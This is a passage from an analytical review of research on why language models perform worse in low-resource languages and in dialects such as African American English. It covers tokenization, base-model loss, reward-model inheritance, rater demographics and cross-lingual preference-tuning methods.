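Chen and Jumelet nevertheless conclude that low-resource languages lose the most in post-training. They measure the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance, which is about 18% in the bottom group and 7% in the top one, based on the averages in the table. The gap narrowed when measured as a ratio of error rates. Errors rose from 2.2% to 5.5% in the top group and from 34.7% to 37.5% in the bottom one, so the ratio between the groups fell from about 16 to 7. Individual languages can still lose more percentage points than English. Gemma 3 27B lost 7.9 points in Hebrew and 3.0 in English.

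Part of the loss may come from how the test presents the sentences. The post-trained models receive them inside a chat template, while the base models receive plain text. The post-trained Gemma 4 31B, from the family with the largest drop, got 76.1% of the pairs right when scored by the probabilities it assigned, but 82.3% when the researchers asked it directly which sentence was correct. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

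The obvious cause of the starting gap is the amount of text in each language. *M-GATE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl and the quality of translations into it, across 29 languages. Average scores were 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. The correlation doesn't show which training stage is responsible, because post-training data tend to be scarce in the same languages.

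*Language Exposure Matters* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it compares small models pretrained on different proportions of English, Dutch and Chinese. A language's share of the pretraining mix accounted for about half the variation in scores in that language ($R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.52). After fine-tuning, $R^2$ fell to 0.37 for English and Dutch and 0.14 for Chinese. The fine-tuning weakened this link without removing it, but it was not preference tuning.

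*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that gaps rarely arise because some languages are inherently harder to learn. It attributes them more to design choices, such as how developers divide the training data between languages and split text into tokens.

### Is the tokenizer to blame?

Tokenizers learn their vocabulary from a sample of text, so they tend to keep common words whole and break rare forms into pieces. "Building" may be one token, while "buildin'" becomes three. If models do worse on dialect because the tokenizer splits it into more pieces, the remedy would be a better tokenizer, and the rest of pretraining might be fine.

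Yang compared seven tokenizers, including those of BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-5. Tweets in African American English (AAE) took about seven more tokens per 100 words than their rewrites in standard English. On texts that a program had converted into five dialects, Appalachian English, AAE and Chicano English needed more tokens than Standard American English, but Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. The order of the dialects by token count was the same for all seven tokenizers, and Yang found no reliable improvement over time.

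The order of the dialects by token sequence length doesn't match how hard they are for language models to predict. Per-token perplexity was about 4.9 times the standard level for Singaporean English and 4.0 times for Indian English, the two dialects with the shortest token sequences, but 2.1 times for Appalachian English, which had the longest. This may be partly because a dialect that leaves out predictable words such as "the" has fewer tokens and a higher average difficulty for those that remain. Even so, fragmentation can't be the main reason Singaporean English is hard for these models to predict.

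Yang also tested whether the tokenizer contributes to the gap. She gave nine chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the ReDial problems in Standard American English and AAE, first with their normal tokens and then with the text split into single characters. The second method splits "buildin'" and "building" in the same way, so any gap caused by uneven splitting should shrink. The accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall.

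The models' internal activations also still differed by dialect. A simple classifier could identify a problem's dialect from these activations more than 99% of the time with normal tokens and at least 86% of the time with characters.

The experiment rules out how the prompt is split into tokens as the main cause of the accuracy gap. It can't rule out that the tokenizer had an effect during pretraining, because all nine models learned from normally tokenized text. If uneven splitting made AAE harder to learn from, the models' parameters would already reflect that, and changing the tokens afterwards wouldn't correct it. The test also used chat models, so it doesn't separate the base model's contribution from that of post-training.

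### How well base models predict AAE

Yang measured the loss of nine base models on 1,200 pairs of ReDial problems. Loss, which pretraining minimises, is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. All nine models had a higher loss on AAE, by 0.47 to 0.66 nats per token and 0.56 on average. This average difference means that the typical probability of the correct token is lower on AAE by a factor of $e^{0.56}$, or about 1.75.

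The floor effect in Ryan and colleagues' word-guessing game could have hidden a gap between dialects in the base models. Loss has no such floor, and it differs clearly between dialects before any post-training. Kou and colleagues also found that their base models already matched British spelling far more than they matched AAE.

Memorisation could inflate Yang's figure. Many of the standard problems come from public benchmarks such as GSM8K and HumanEval, which the base models may have seen in pretraining, whereas the AAE versions are newer and rarer. Memorisation probably isn't the whole explanation, because the difference in perplexity was even larger on tweets, whose standard versions are rewrites that few other websites would have copied.

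A more likely cause is a lack of good AAE text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open pretraining datasets often underrepresent and misrepresent AAE. Developers also use automatic filters to remove low-quality or toxic web pages, and a filter that rates AAE worse than other text would remove more of it.

But a higher loss doesn't prove that a model understands a text less well, because a clear sentence can still be hard to predict. Yang compared the meanings of texts using a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. On a scale where 1 means identical, AAE tweets and their standard rewrites scored 0.92, against 0.41 for unrelated texts. This suggests that models can represent the two versions as having much the same meaning, even though one is harder to predict.

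### Do models learn the same thing from both dialects?

Yang then asked what a base model would learn from each version of a problem. The gradient of the loss, $g$, shows how to adjust the parameters to make a text more likely. After a small training step of size $\eta$ on text $a$, the loss on text $b$ changes by roughly

$$-\eta\; g_a\cdot g_b$$

Training on one text helps with the other if their gradients point the same way, and makes no difference if the gradients are at right angles. Yang measured the angle by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for right angles. Each gradient has billions of entries, so she first compressed it to 8,192 numbers with a method that roughly preserves these similarities.

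Two versions of a problem have the same content, so one might expect them to produce more similar gradients than two unrelated problems. They didn't:

| Compared with a Standard American problem | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| an unrelated Standard American problem | 0.57 |
| the same problem, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| the same problem, random characters inserted at a rate of 5% | 0.47 |
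| the same problem, 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 |
| the same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| the same problem, random capital letters | 0.34 |
| the same problem, alternating capital letters | 0.29 |

If the gradients are equally long, a similarity of 0.35 means that a small step on the standard version lowers the loss on the AAE version 35% as much as an equal step on the AAE version would. That would slow the transfer of learning between the dialects in pretraining, where there is far more standard text than AAE text.

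But the table also shows that random noise has an effect similar to that of dialect, and odd capital letters have a slightly larger one. The gradients seem to reflect the surface of a text much more than its content. The "unrelated" problems also share a style and sometimes stock sentences, which would raise their similarity.

The gradients don't explain the accuracy gap either. Capital letters changed the gradients more than AAE did, but AAE lowered accuracy far more than any of Yang's noisy or translated versions did. Within AAE, gradient similarity had almost no correlation (−0.01) with whether a model solved both versions of a problem.

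Since Yang trained no models, her gradients show how one more training step would change a finished base model, not how pretraining shaped it. A direct test would be to pretrain several small models on data mixtures with different amounts of AAE, as *Language Exposure Matters* does with languages, and compare their accuracy in both dialects.

### What reward models inherit

The base model can also affect preference tuning through the reward model, which starts as a copy of a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama tended to give higher ranks to words for individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher ranks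 to words for relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The differences were moderate (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43).

The ten models also differed in their preference data. To remove that difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap in values was widest at the start of training, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, and then held steady.

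In experiments with a second dataset, the amount of data ranged from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. It took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. In a further experiment, even that many didn't close Qwen2.5 3B's gap with Llama or Gemma.

The chat models' values might have come from post-training, so Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the pretrained versions of the same two models give to 82 of the nouns. They found the same pattern. They also scored words by the log ratio of two models' probabilities, a formula closely related to DPO's implicit reward. Across all 21 pairings of a Llama chat model with a Gemma chat model, "Freedom" scored further toward Llama than "Love" did. The pattern is robust, but the evidence that it began in pretraining comes from a single pair of small models.

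This evidence doesn't cover dialects or languages other than English, and the question of what the greatest thing is has no correct answer. The design is still relevant because it shows that two reward models can learn from the same judgements and still disagree because they started from different base models. So when one reward model is worse in Hindi than another, the cause may be its base model rather than its preference data.

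A base model's weak Hindi might be even harder to overcome than its preference for "freedom", because English preference pairs can push against a value but contain nothing that would teach a model Hindi. For dialect, Yang's results hint that the starting point matters. A reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B favoured problems in Standard American English, while one from the same developer built on the chat version favoured those in AAE.

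### The countries Starling prefers

A reward model's preferences do not necessarily carry over to the chatbot trained with it. Ryan and colleagues examined this with Starling, whose reward model is public. They collected 554 questions about countries from the forum r/AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag, and made an answer template for each. They filled each template with each of 181 countries, scored the answers with the reward model, and averaged each country's rank across the questions. They reversed the ranks for negative questions, such as which country people would never want to visit.

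For the 19 countries that Gallup asked Americans about in both 2017 and 2023, the reward model's ranking closely followed public opinion (Spearman correlation of 0.926 with the 2017 poll and 0.849 with the 2023 poll). The full ranking is odder, with Morocco first, just ahead of the United States, and Germany behind Jordan and Swaziland.

Ryan and colleagues then ranked the countries by the probability that each of nine language models assigned to the same sentences. Models from the same base family gave very similar rankings. Starling's ranking was close to those of Mistral and OpenChat, the models it came from, but had little in common with its reward model's ranking. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model doesn't shape a chatbot's behaviour on topics absent from the training prompts, and that the chatbot keeps its base model's preferences on those topics.

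This is plausible, because RLHF only rewards answers to prompts in its dataset. If no prompt is about countries, the reward model never scores an opinion about Morocco, and any effect on such opinions must come from training on other topics. Similarly, a reward model that gives AAE lower scores would have little direct influence if AAE hardly ever appeared in the prompts or answers.

But the test could have missed a real change. The probability of a sentence about Morocco depends heavily on how common the name is in pretraining text and how the tokenizer splits it, and models in one family share both. This could keep the rankings similar even if RLHF had changed the probabilities. A more sensitive test would subtract OpenChat's log probability for each answer from Starling's. Under the ideal RLHF solution, that difference is $r(x,y)/\beta$ minus a term that depends only on the question. So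 if the reward had carried over to these questions, the differences would follow the reward model's ranking.

Training a model on opinions can change its answers to questions outside the training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. They varied the share of examples with each group's answer and held some questions out. Whether trained with SFT, DPO or GRPO, the models also moved towards the majority view on the held-out questions, though less than on the training questions.

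The held-out questions came from the same surveys as the training data, so they were much closer to it than questions about flags were to Starling's training data. But in another test, Liu and colleagues trained smaller models only on a larger model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems, and the smaller models also picked up some of the larger model's political lean. Ryan and colleagues' conclusion therefore looks too strong as a general rule. How far preferences spread probably depends on the method and on how similar the topics are.

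Liu and colleagues also found that DPO preserves more of a model's starting behavior than SFT does. They prepared eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data could bring all of them back to the middle. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started, and the most extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. This fits the DPO loss, which measures every change relative to the starting model. The initial lean came from SFT rather than pretraining, but DPO would probably preserve a lean from pretraining in the same way.

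### Starting gaps and later changes

How much of a finished model's gap was already in its base model depends on the task. On MultiBLiMP, nearly all of the gap was already there. In the word-guessing game, SFT widened Mistral's gap between American and Indian English by about 14 points, from about one point in the base model, although the floor effect makes that starting figure hard to trust. On MMLU, Dang and colleagues' model was as far behind in Hindi before DPO as after it, so the gap predates preference tuning. Without base-model scores, we cannot tell how much of it came from pretraining and how much from SFT.

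Changes at the preference stage need a different explanation. Something in the preference training itself must have caused the losses in Bengali Lee and colleagues found and the drop in British spelling during DPO that Kou and colleagues saw.

The base model can still affect the size of such a change. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the same training on English mathematics improved Bengali performance far more in one base model than in another. Lee and colleagues likewise suspect that preference tuning harmed performance in Bengali because their models were so weak in it beforehand.

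Fine-tuning can still narrow a gap that exists in the base model. *PolyFact* (2026) describes training OLMo 2 7B with GRPO to recall facts consistently across languages. Accuracy rose most in the languages where the base model was weakest, which narrowed the gap. It also rose by 11 to 13 points in Catalan, Dutch and Vietnamese, which were not in the training data. The base model must already have encoded many of these facts but could not easily express them in those languages.

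Separating the base model's influence from that of the preference data would take an experiment that combines several of each. Christian and colleagues did this for values. Repeating their experiment with Bengali or AAE answers, and measuring pairwise accuracy instead of the ranks of single words, would show how much of a reward model's weakness comes from its base model. No published study seems to have done this.

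## How much depends on who gives the feedback?

The people who give feedback influence a model's tone and the values it expresses. There is much less evidence that they cause gaps in how well it answers in different languages and dialects. Most studies of raters measure opinions or offensiveness, not the quality of answers, and GPT-4 did the rating for many open models.

### How raters could cause a gap

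Raters, and how developers recruit and instruct them, could cause a gap in at least four ways, and each would show up differently in the preference data.

| Cause | What it would leave in the data |
|---|---|
| Few raters read the language well | Labels close to chance, with low agreement between raters |
| Raters misread a dialect | Labels that are wrong in the same direction, often with high agreement |
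| Instructions reward formal prose | Winners more formal than losers, even when the content is equally good |
| Few prompts come from the group | Sound labels, but very few of them |

Developers usually check labels by measuring how often raters agree. This check would expose raters who can't follow Bengali, but not a misreading of African American English that most raters share.

A small group can lose out even when its members rate carefully. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to B four times out of five, and the other 10% prefer B just as strongly. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of the comparisons. The DPO loss doesn't account for who gave each rating, so it is lowest when A's implied score is $\log(0.74/0.26)$, or about 1.05, above B's. For the smaller group alone, B would lead by 1.39. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports this pattern in real training runs, where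 DPO raised the score margins for majority preferences while those for minority preferences stayed negative and kept falling.

This is less of a problem for languages than for dialects. A prompt in Swahili shows that the user reads Swahili, so a model can learn one preference for Swahili prompts and another for English ones. But when an AAE speaker writes to a chatbot in Standard English, the prompt doesn't show that they speak AAE.

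### Raters who find AAE offensive

The best evidence that raters misread a dialect comes from content moderation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that features of African American English (AAE) correlated with "toxic" labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets in AAE offensive. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found a similar bias in all five labelled Twitter datasets they tested.

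Sap and colleagues also found in an experiment that telling raters a tweet's likely dialect made them significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweets were the same, so part of the bias must come from how people read them. A correlation alone couldn't establish this, because the AAE tweets in a dataset might really be ruder.

The raters' beliefs matter too. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a follow-up study, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* adds that such raters were also more likely to rate AAE as toxic. Recruitment can make this worse. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that people who don't speak AAE are overrepresented among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a common source of raters.

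Preference raters, by contrast, mostly compare a chatbot's answers, which are nearly always in Standard English, so they rarely get the chance to reject one for being in AAE. But a rater who misreads an AAE request as hostile might prefer a refusal or a lecture to a helpful answer. The effect Sap and colleagues found could plausibly lead to worse answers for AAE speakers in this way, but the moderation studies don't test that.

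### Who rated InstructGPT's answers?

OpenAI published more about its early raters than most developers have since. Of about 40 contractors, 19 answered a survey by Ouyang and colleagues. The percentages imply that 18 gave a nationality: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one each from seven other countries, including India, Brazil and Zimbabwe. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) says that 53% of the raters were based in Southeast Asia, but that figure is the share of respondents who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian.

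Bangladeshi and Filipino raters had few prompts, if any, on which to use their knowledge of Bengali or Tagalog. A classifier marked about 96% of the prompts as English, and Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99% or more. The other languages the classifier found include Swahili and Malayalam but not Bengali or Tagalog.

OpenAI also chose raters partly for how well they agreed with its own researchers. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompts, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. A Bangladeshi contractor with different taste in answers was therefore less likely to get the job. The raters came from many countries but were selected partly for judging as OpenAI's researchers did, so their nationality is a poor guide to what they preferred.

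The published instructions require "clear language" but not formal prose, and they warn against assuming that "football" means the American game. In borderline cases, raters were to pick the answer they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". Many people expect customer service in polite, standard language, so this rule could favour such answers even though it doesn't mention style. But these instructions were for the final evaluation, and those for the training data differed in some respects. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers at Anthropic selected raters with strong writing skills, expecting them to be better judges. Such raters may also care more about polish than most users do.

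### Do raters pass on their own English?

Some commentators have suggested that chatbots overuse words like "delve" because many raters live in African countries where such words are more common. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested part of this idea in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the same medical abstracts, and listed the words that the chat version used more. For example, the base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the chat version used it 51.4 times. They then asked 400 people from the Global South, 90% of them from Africa, to choose between paired abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of these words and one with few.

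After exclusions for inattention, the raters chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their regression allows for this, and its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points. On that basis, an even split is well within the margin of error. (The regression's tiny p-value comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%.)

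Even a preference this slight could matter if it is real, because preference tuning can amplify it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 52.4% corresponds to a score lead of 0.096. In the ideal RLHF solution with $\beta = 0.1$, that lead multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{0.96}$, or about 2.6.

But the experiment doesn't show that the taste is African. It had no comparison group from elsewhere, and Juzek and Ward say they can't tell whether dialect, age or the task explains the choices. People skimming unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality.

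### Preference data from more countries

Newer datasets involve far more people. The largest effort before 2025 to record who these people are was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, with raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Nvidia, covers 13 languages besides English. The table compares these three datasets with Anthropic's older data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

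| Dataset | Raters | Countries | Comparisons | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data (2022) | 115 | not listed | 169,352 | 0% |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 75 (by birth) | 27,172 | 1% |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 5 | 233,319 | 66% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | over 6,400 | 77 | 40,476 | 20% |

PRISM's raters disagreed about which models were best. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B rose seven places among people in Africa, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Some of these differences are probably noise, because rankings based on 100 people varied a lot. Kirk and colleagues also steered most conversations towards values and controversial topics, where they expected people to disagree most.

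People agreed much more on the basics of a good answer. When they rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100, factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89. Reflecting their own values averaged only 54, and those ratings varied far more. If people in different countries want much the same from an answer about tax forms, replacing one country's competent raters with another's should matter less for those questions than for questions about abortion. This is only suggestive, because what people said they wanted was a poor guide to how they rated real conversations. PRISM also included only English speakers, so it can't show what Hindi or Swahili speakers want in their own languages.

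Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose the model. When 100 randomly drawn white Americans picked the model they rated highest, the population did slightly better on average than when 100 representative Americans picked, even though people who weren't white did worse.

### Raters can only choose from what they see

Recruiting a wider range of people doesn't help if all the answers they compare are alike. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied widely within every country. The 21 language models they tested nearly always gave English answers that leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. Someone who wanted a religious reply to a message about grief would often not find one among four sampled answers.

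To find out whether this affects training, they had a GPT-4o judge pick the answers to PRISM's prompts that best fitted a chosen set of values. When the judge chose from PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned models beat their starting versions only about as often as chance. Win rates rose to between 70% and 90% when it chose from four deliberately different answers that a single model had written for each prompt. The judge was the same both times, so the difference came from the answers it was given.

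The same limit probably applies to dialect. In the preference data that Kou and colleagues examined, the two replies to an AAE prompt usually contained the same amount of AAE. In those cases, raters of any background had no way to show that they preferred a reply in AAE.

Cleaning the data can also remove minority views. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people rated each pair of answers, and Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most. If two of five raters speak a dialect and prefer one answer, and the other three prefer the other, this step drops the dialect speakers' ratings. It is a sensible way to filter out careless work, but it can also remove careful ratings that reflect a different point of view.

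In the same dataset, one company supplied the raters for general questions, science and code, and another supplied those for the multilingual part. The multilingual raters rated more pairs as close to a tie, and Wang and colleagues left ties out when training reward models. They suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Either way, the non-English data carry a weaker signal per example, and there are fewer examples. The multilingual part has roughly 2,400 examples in Chinese and 170 in Indonesian, and none in Swahili, Bengali, Hindi or Arabic.

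Much of the work in 2026 treats countries more as sources of opinions than as places with their own languages. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses PRISM to train reward models for seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. *PALMs* (2026) trains a separate model for each country in Community Alignment, but first translates the Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian examples into English so that language won't affect the comparison. Translation is reasonable for studying values, but it removes the information needed to study answers in those languages.

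*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned answers to an international values survey into about 500,000 synthetic preference examples for 20 countries. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting models' answers more representative of their national values. But the survey respondents never rated a chatbot's answers, so the examples contain no information about whether respondents found its Hindi or Japanese clear.

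### When GPT-4 is the rater

Human raters can't directly explain most of what Ryan and colleagues found, because GPT-4 supplied the preferences for three of their four chat models. Those preferences come from two datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, whose examples are all in English. People could have influenced the preferences only indirectly, for example by writing the prompts or by rating answers during GPT-4's training. *Decoding Alignment* found that OpenAI has published nothing about the raters for GPT-4 or its successors.

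The fourth model, Llama 2 Chat, had human raters but no public SFT version. The study therefore has no before-and-after comparison for preference tuning on human judgements, so we can't tell from it whether human raters would have widened the gaps more or less than GPT-4 did.

A model's own preferences affect how it rates answers. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' labels with those of human raters on content moderation. On three of its four datasets, the models' labels were furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The study covered judgements of harm rather than of answer quality, but it suggests that AI feedback may resemble some groups' judgements more than others'.

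Preference tuning might make a model worse at judging what other groups prefer. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) examined models' internal activations as they processed PRISM's answers. In a pretrained model, the answers people chose and those they rejected formed distinct clusters on average. After post-training, this separation was much smaller or absent. The paper takes this as support for the idea that a model aligned to one set of preferences can't recognise another. That goes beyond the evidence, since a model may represent the difference in some other way. It would be easy to test the same models as judges for different groups.

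Human raters remain important for training commercial models. In 2025, Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, even though they could have used the strongest models for the labeling.

### Do human raters explain national bias?

The title of Bladon and Bent's *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026) suggests that much depends on who gives the feedback. They tested the base and chat versions of seven models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They gave each model accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. The tests covered 28 pairs of countries in English, French and Chinese.

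The main score is the log odds of siding with China, averaged over its opponents. Zero is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. These are the results in English for the four Chinese models:

| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

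Qwen went from near neutral to odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China, so in six of the seven pairs the change fits the developer's country or region. A fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided one time in eight (p = 0.125). A second test that accounts for the size of the changes gives p = 0.032, but much of the average change comes from Qwen.

For the Western models, "towards the developer" means away from China rather than towards the developer's own country. The French model, Mistral, disfavoured France when prompted in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when prompted in French (+0.45). Its base version is almost impossible to score because it gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%.

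These results support the second half of the title better than the first. If six of the base models really are close to neutral, the bias in the chat models doesn't come straight from the pretraining data. But Bladon and Bent didn't study raters. The step from base to chat model includes SFT text, preference labels, safety training and company policy, and they say they can't separate the effects of these. They also can't rule out that post-training exposed a bias the base models already had.

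The direction of the changes isn't good evidence about raters either, because a company's raters often live in other countries. OpenAI is an American company, but only three of the 18 InstructGPT raters who gave a nationality were American. If raters' loyalties were the cause, a model should lean towards the countries where its developer hires raters. SFT data or company policy could explain a lean towards the developer's own country at least as well as raters' loyalties could.

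Studies that separate the training stages also suggest that preference raters are not the main source of a model's values. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that SFT largely sets the values a model expresses, and that preference tuning on widely used datasets barely changes them because the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. Preference tuning could override what SFT had taught when it used synthetic pairs that differed more in values. Ryan and colleagues compared models with survey answers from seven countries and found that post-training moved all four chat models, including the three that used GPT-4 as the rater, closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. A model can therefore come to lean toward one country's opinions without any people choosing between answers. People may still be responsible in a broader sense, since they write SFT examples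 and decide company policy.

All of this concerns opinions, so even a proven link between raters and national bias wouldn't show that raters cause gaps in answer quality. A model could side with China in every dispute and still explain a tax form equally well in Chinese and English.

### Changing only the raters

Lee and colleagues' Bengali pairs were translated from English pairs and kept their labels, so a difference between English and Bengali raters can't explain the losses in Bengali. Translation errors might have made some labels wrong, however.

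Researchers could measure the raters' effect directly by having different groups rate the same answers to the same prompts, then training a separate copy of the same SFT model on each group's ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to this design in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related questions, drawn from 1,761 prompt-answer pairs. They trained seven models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, such as Black and white participants.

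Who gave the ratings mattered a good deal for emotional awareness and much less for toxicity, relative to the overall effect of training. Training on everyone's ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.083 and lowered toxicity by 0.243. Models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings, and those trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives'. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

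But each person rated only five pairs, so two groups may have rated partly different material from the same pool. GPT-4o mini scored the finished models, and its scores for emotional awareness may match one group's understanding of the quality more closely than another's. Black participants had rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness than white participants had, which suggests that the groups understood the quality differently. If each group had judged the finished models, each might have preferred the one trained on its own ratings.

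The experiment also didn't test answers in different dialects or compare quality across languages. For AAE, a similar study would need prompts written by AAE speakers and some candidate answers in AAE for raters to choose from. AAE speakers and other users would then compare a model trained on AAE speakers' ratings with one trained on the usual raters' ratings, without knowing which was which. If AAE speakers preferred the first model and other users had no preference, the usual choice of raters would be putting AAE speakers at a disadvantage. Adding a model trained on GPT-4's ratings would show which group's judgement AI feedback reflects.

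## Which changes to preference tuning narrow the gaps?

Several changes to preference tuning improve answers in languages other than English, but few of them clearly help weaker languages more than English. The most striking improvement is in Swahili and Bengali, where ordinary DPO made answers worse and ranking answers across languages undid that harm in two of three models. English still usually gained more. For dialects, researchers have taught one small model to adapt to users of African American English (AAE) and Singlish, with some side effects.

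A gap narrows only when the weaker language gains more than the strongest one. Most papers instead test whether a new method beats DPO in each language. A method can do that and still leave Swahili further behind English than it was before preference tuning. Adding languages to the preference data doesn't guarantee a narrower gap either. In Dang and colleagues' largest DPO run, which used equal amounts of data in 23 languages, English still gained far more than the other languages did on average.

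### Ranking answers across languages

When Lee and colleagues trained models with DPO on Swahili and English pairs, nothing in the loss linked an answer in one language to its translation in the other. Their own method, Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO), puts four answers to each Swahili prompt in a single order:

1. the good answer in Swahili;
2. the good answer in English;
3. the bad answer in Swahili;
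4. the bad answer in English.

The model then learns from all six pairs in this list. Some teach it to prefer Swahili for a Swahili prompt, and others to prefer good content, even when the good answer is in English and the bad one in Swahili. The ranking part of the loss is

$$\sum_{i \text{ above } j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\Big(1+e^{-\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_i)-h_\theta(x,y_j)]}\Big)$$

where $h_\theta$ is the change in an answer's log probability since training began, as in DPO. With only one pair and $\Delta_{ij}=1$, this is exactly the DPO loss. The weight $\Delta_{ij}$ grows with the difference in value between two answers. Lee and colleagues set the four values to 9, 7, 5 and 4, so that the step from bad to good Swahili (4 points) counts for more than the step from good English to good Swahili (2 points). As in their DPO runs, they also train the model to imitate the good answer.

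The table shows win rates against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-5. The last column comes from the same training runs as the CRPO column.

| Language and model | DPO | CRPO | English, after CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, Llama 2 7B | 38.1% | 43.7% | 60.0% |
| Swahili, Llama 3 8B | 47.0% | 62.2% | 60.1% |
| Swahili, Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Bengali, Llama 2 7B | 35.7% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
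| Bengali, Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 55.7% | 57.6% |
| Bengali, Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 48.6% | 55.9% |

CRPO did much less damage than DPO, beating it in every row, often by a wide margin. But English still gained more than the two weakest languages, Swahili and Bengali, in five of six runs, and the exception, Swahili in Llama 3, is within the margin of error. Both languages still got worse in Llama 2. Chinese, Indonesian and Korean gained more than English in eight of nine runs, by up to 9.7 points.

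GPT-5 also translated the training pairs, so it may favour answers that resemble its own translations. This concern is somewhat weaker for Swahili, because a separate reward model scored the CRPO answers above the SFT answers for all three models, including Llama 2, where GPT-5 preferred the SFT answers. Lee and colleagues did not report this check for Bengali or English.

The Swahili problem may be partly that models drift into other languages. When Lee and colleagues changed the values so that even a bad Swahili answer ranked above a good English one, Llama 3's win rate in Swahili rose from 62.2% to 67.1%, while the other four languages did slightly worse. But ranking isn't enough by itself. PRO, an older ranking method trained on the same budget, won only 11.4% of Swahili comparisons with Llama 3. Its answers were generally in the right language but poor.

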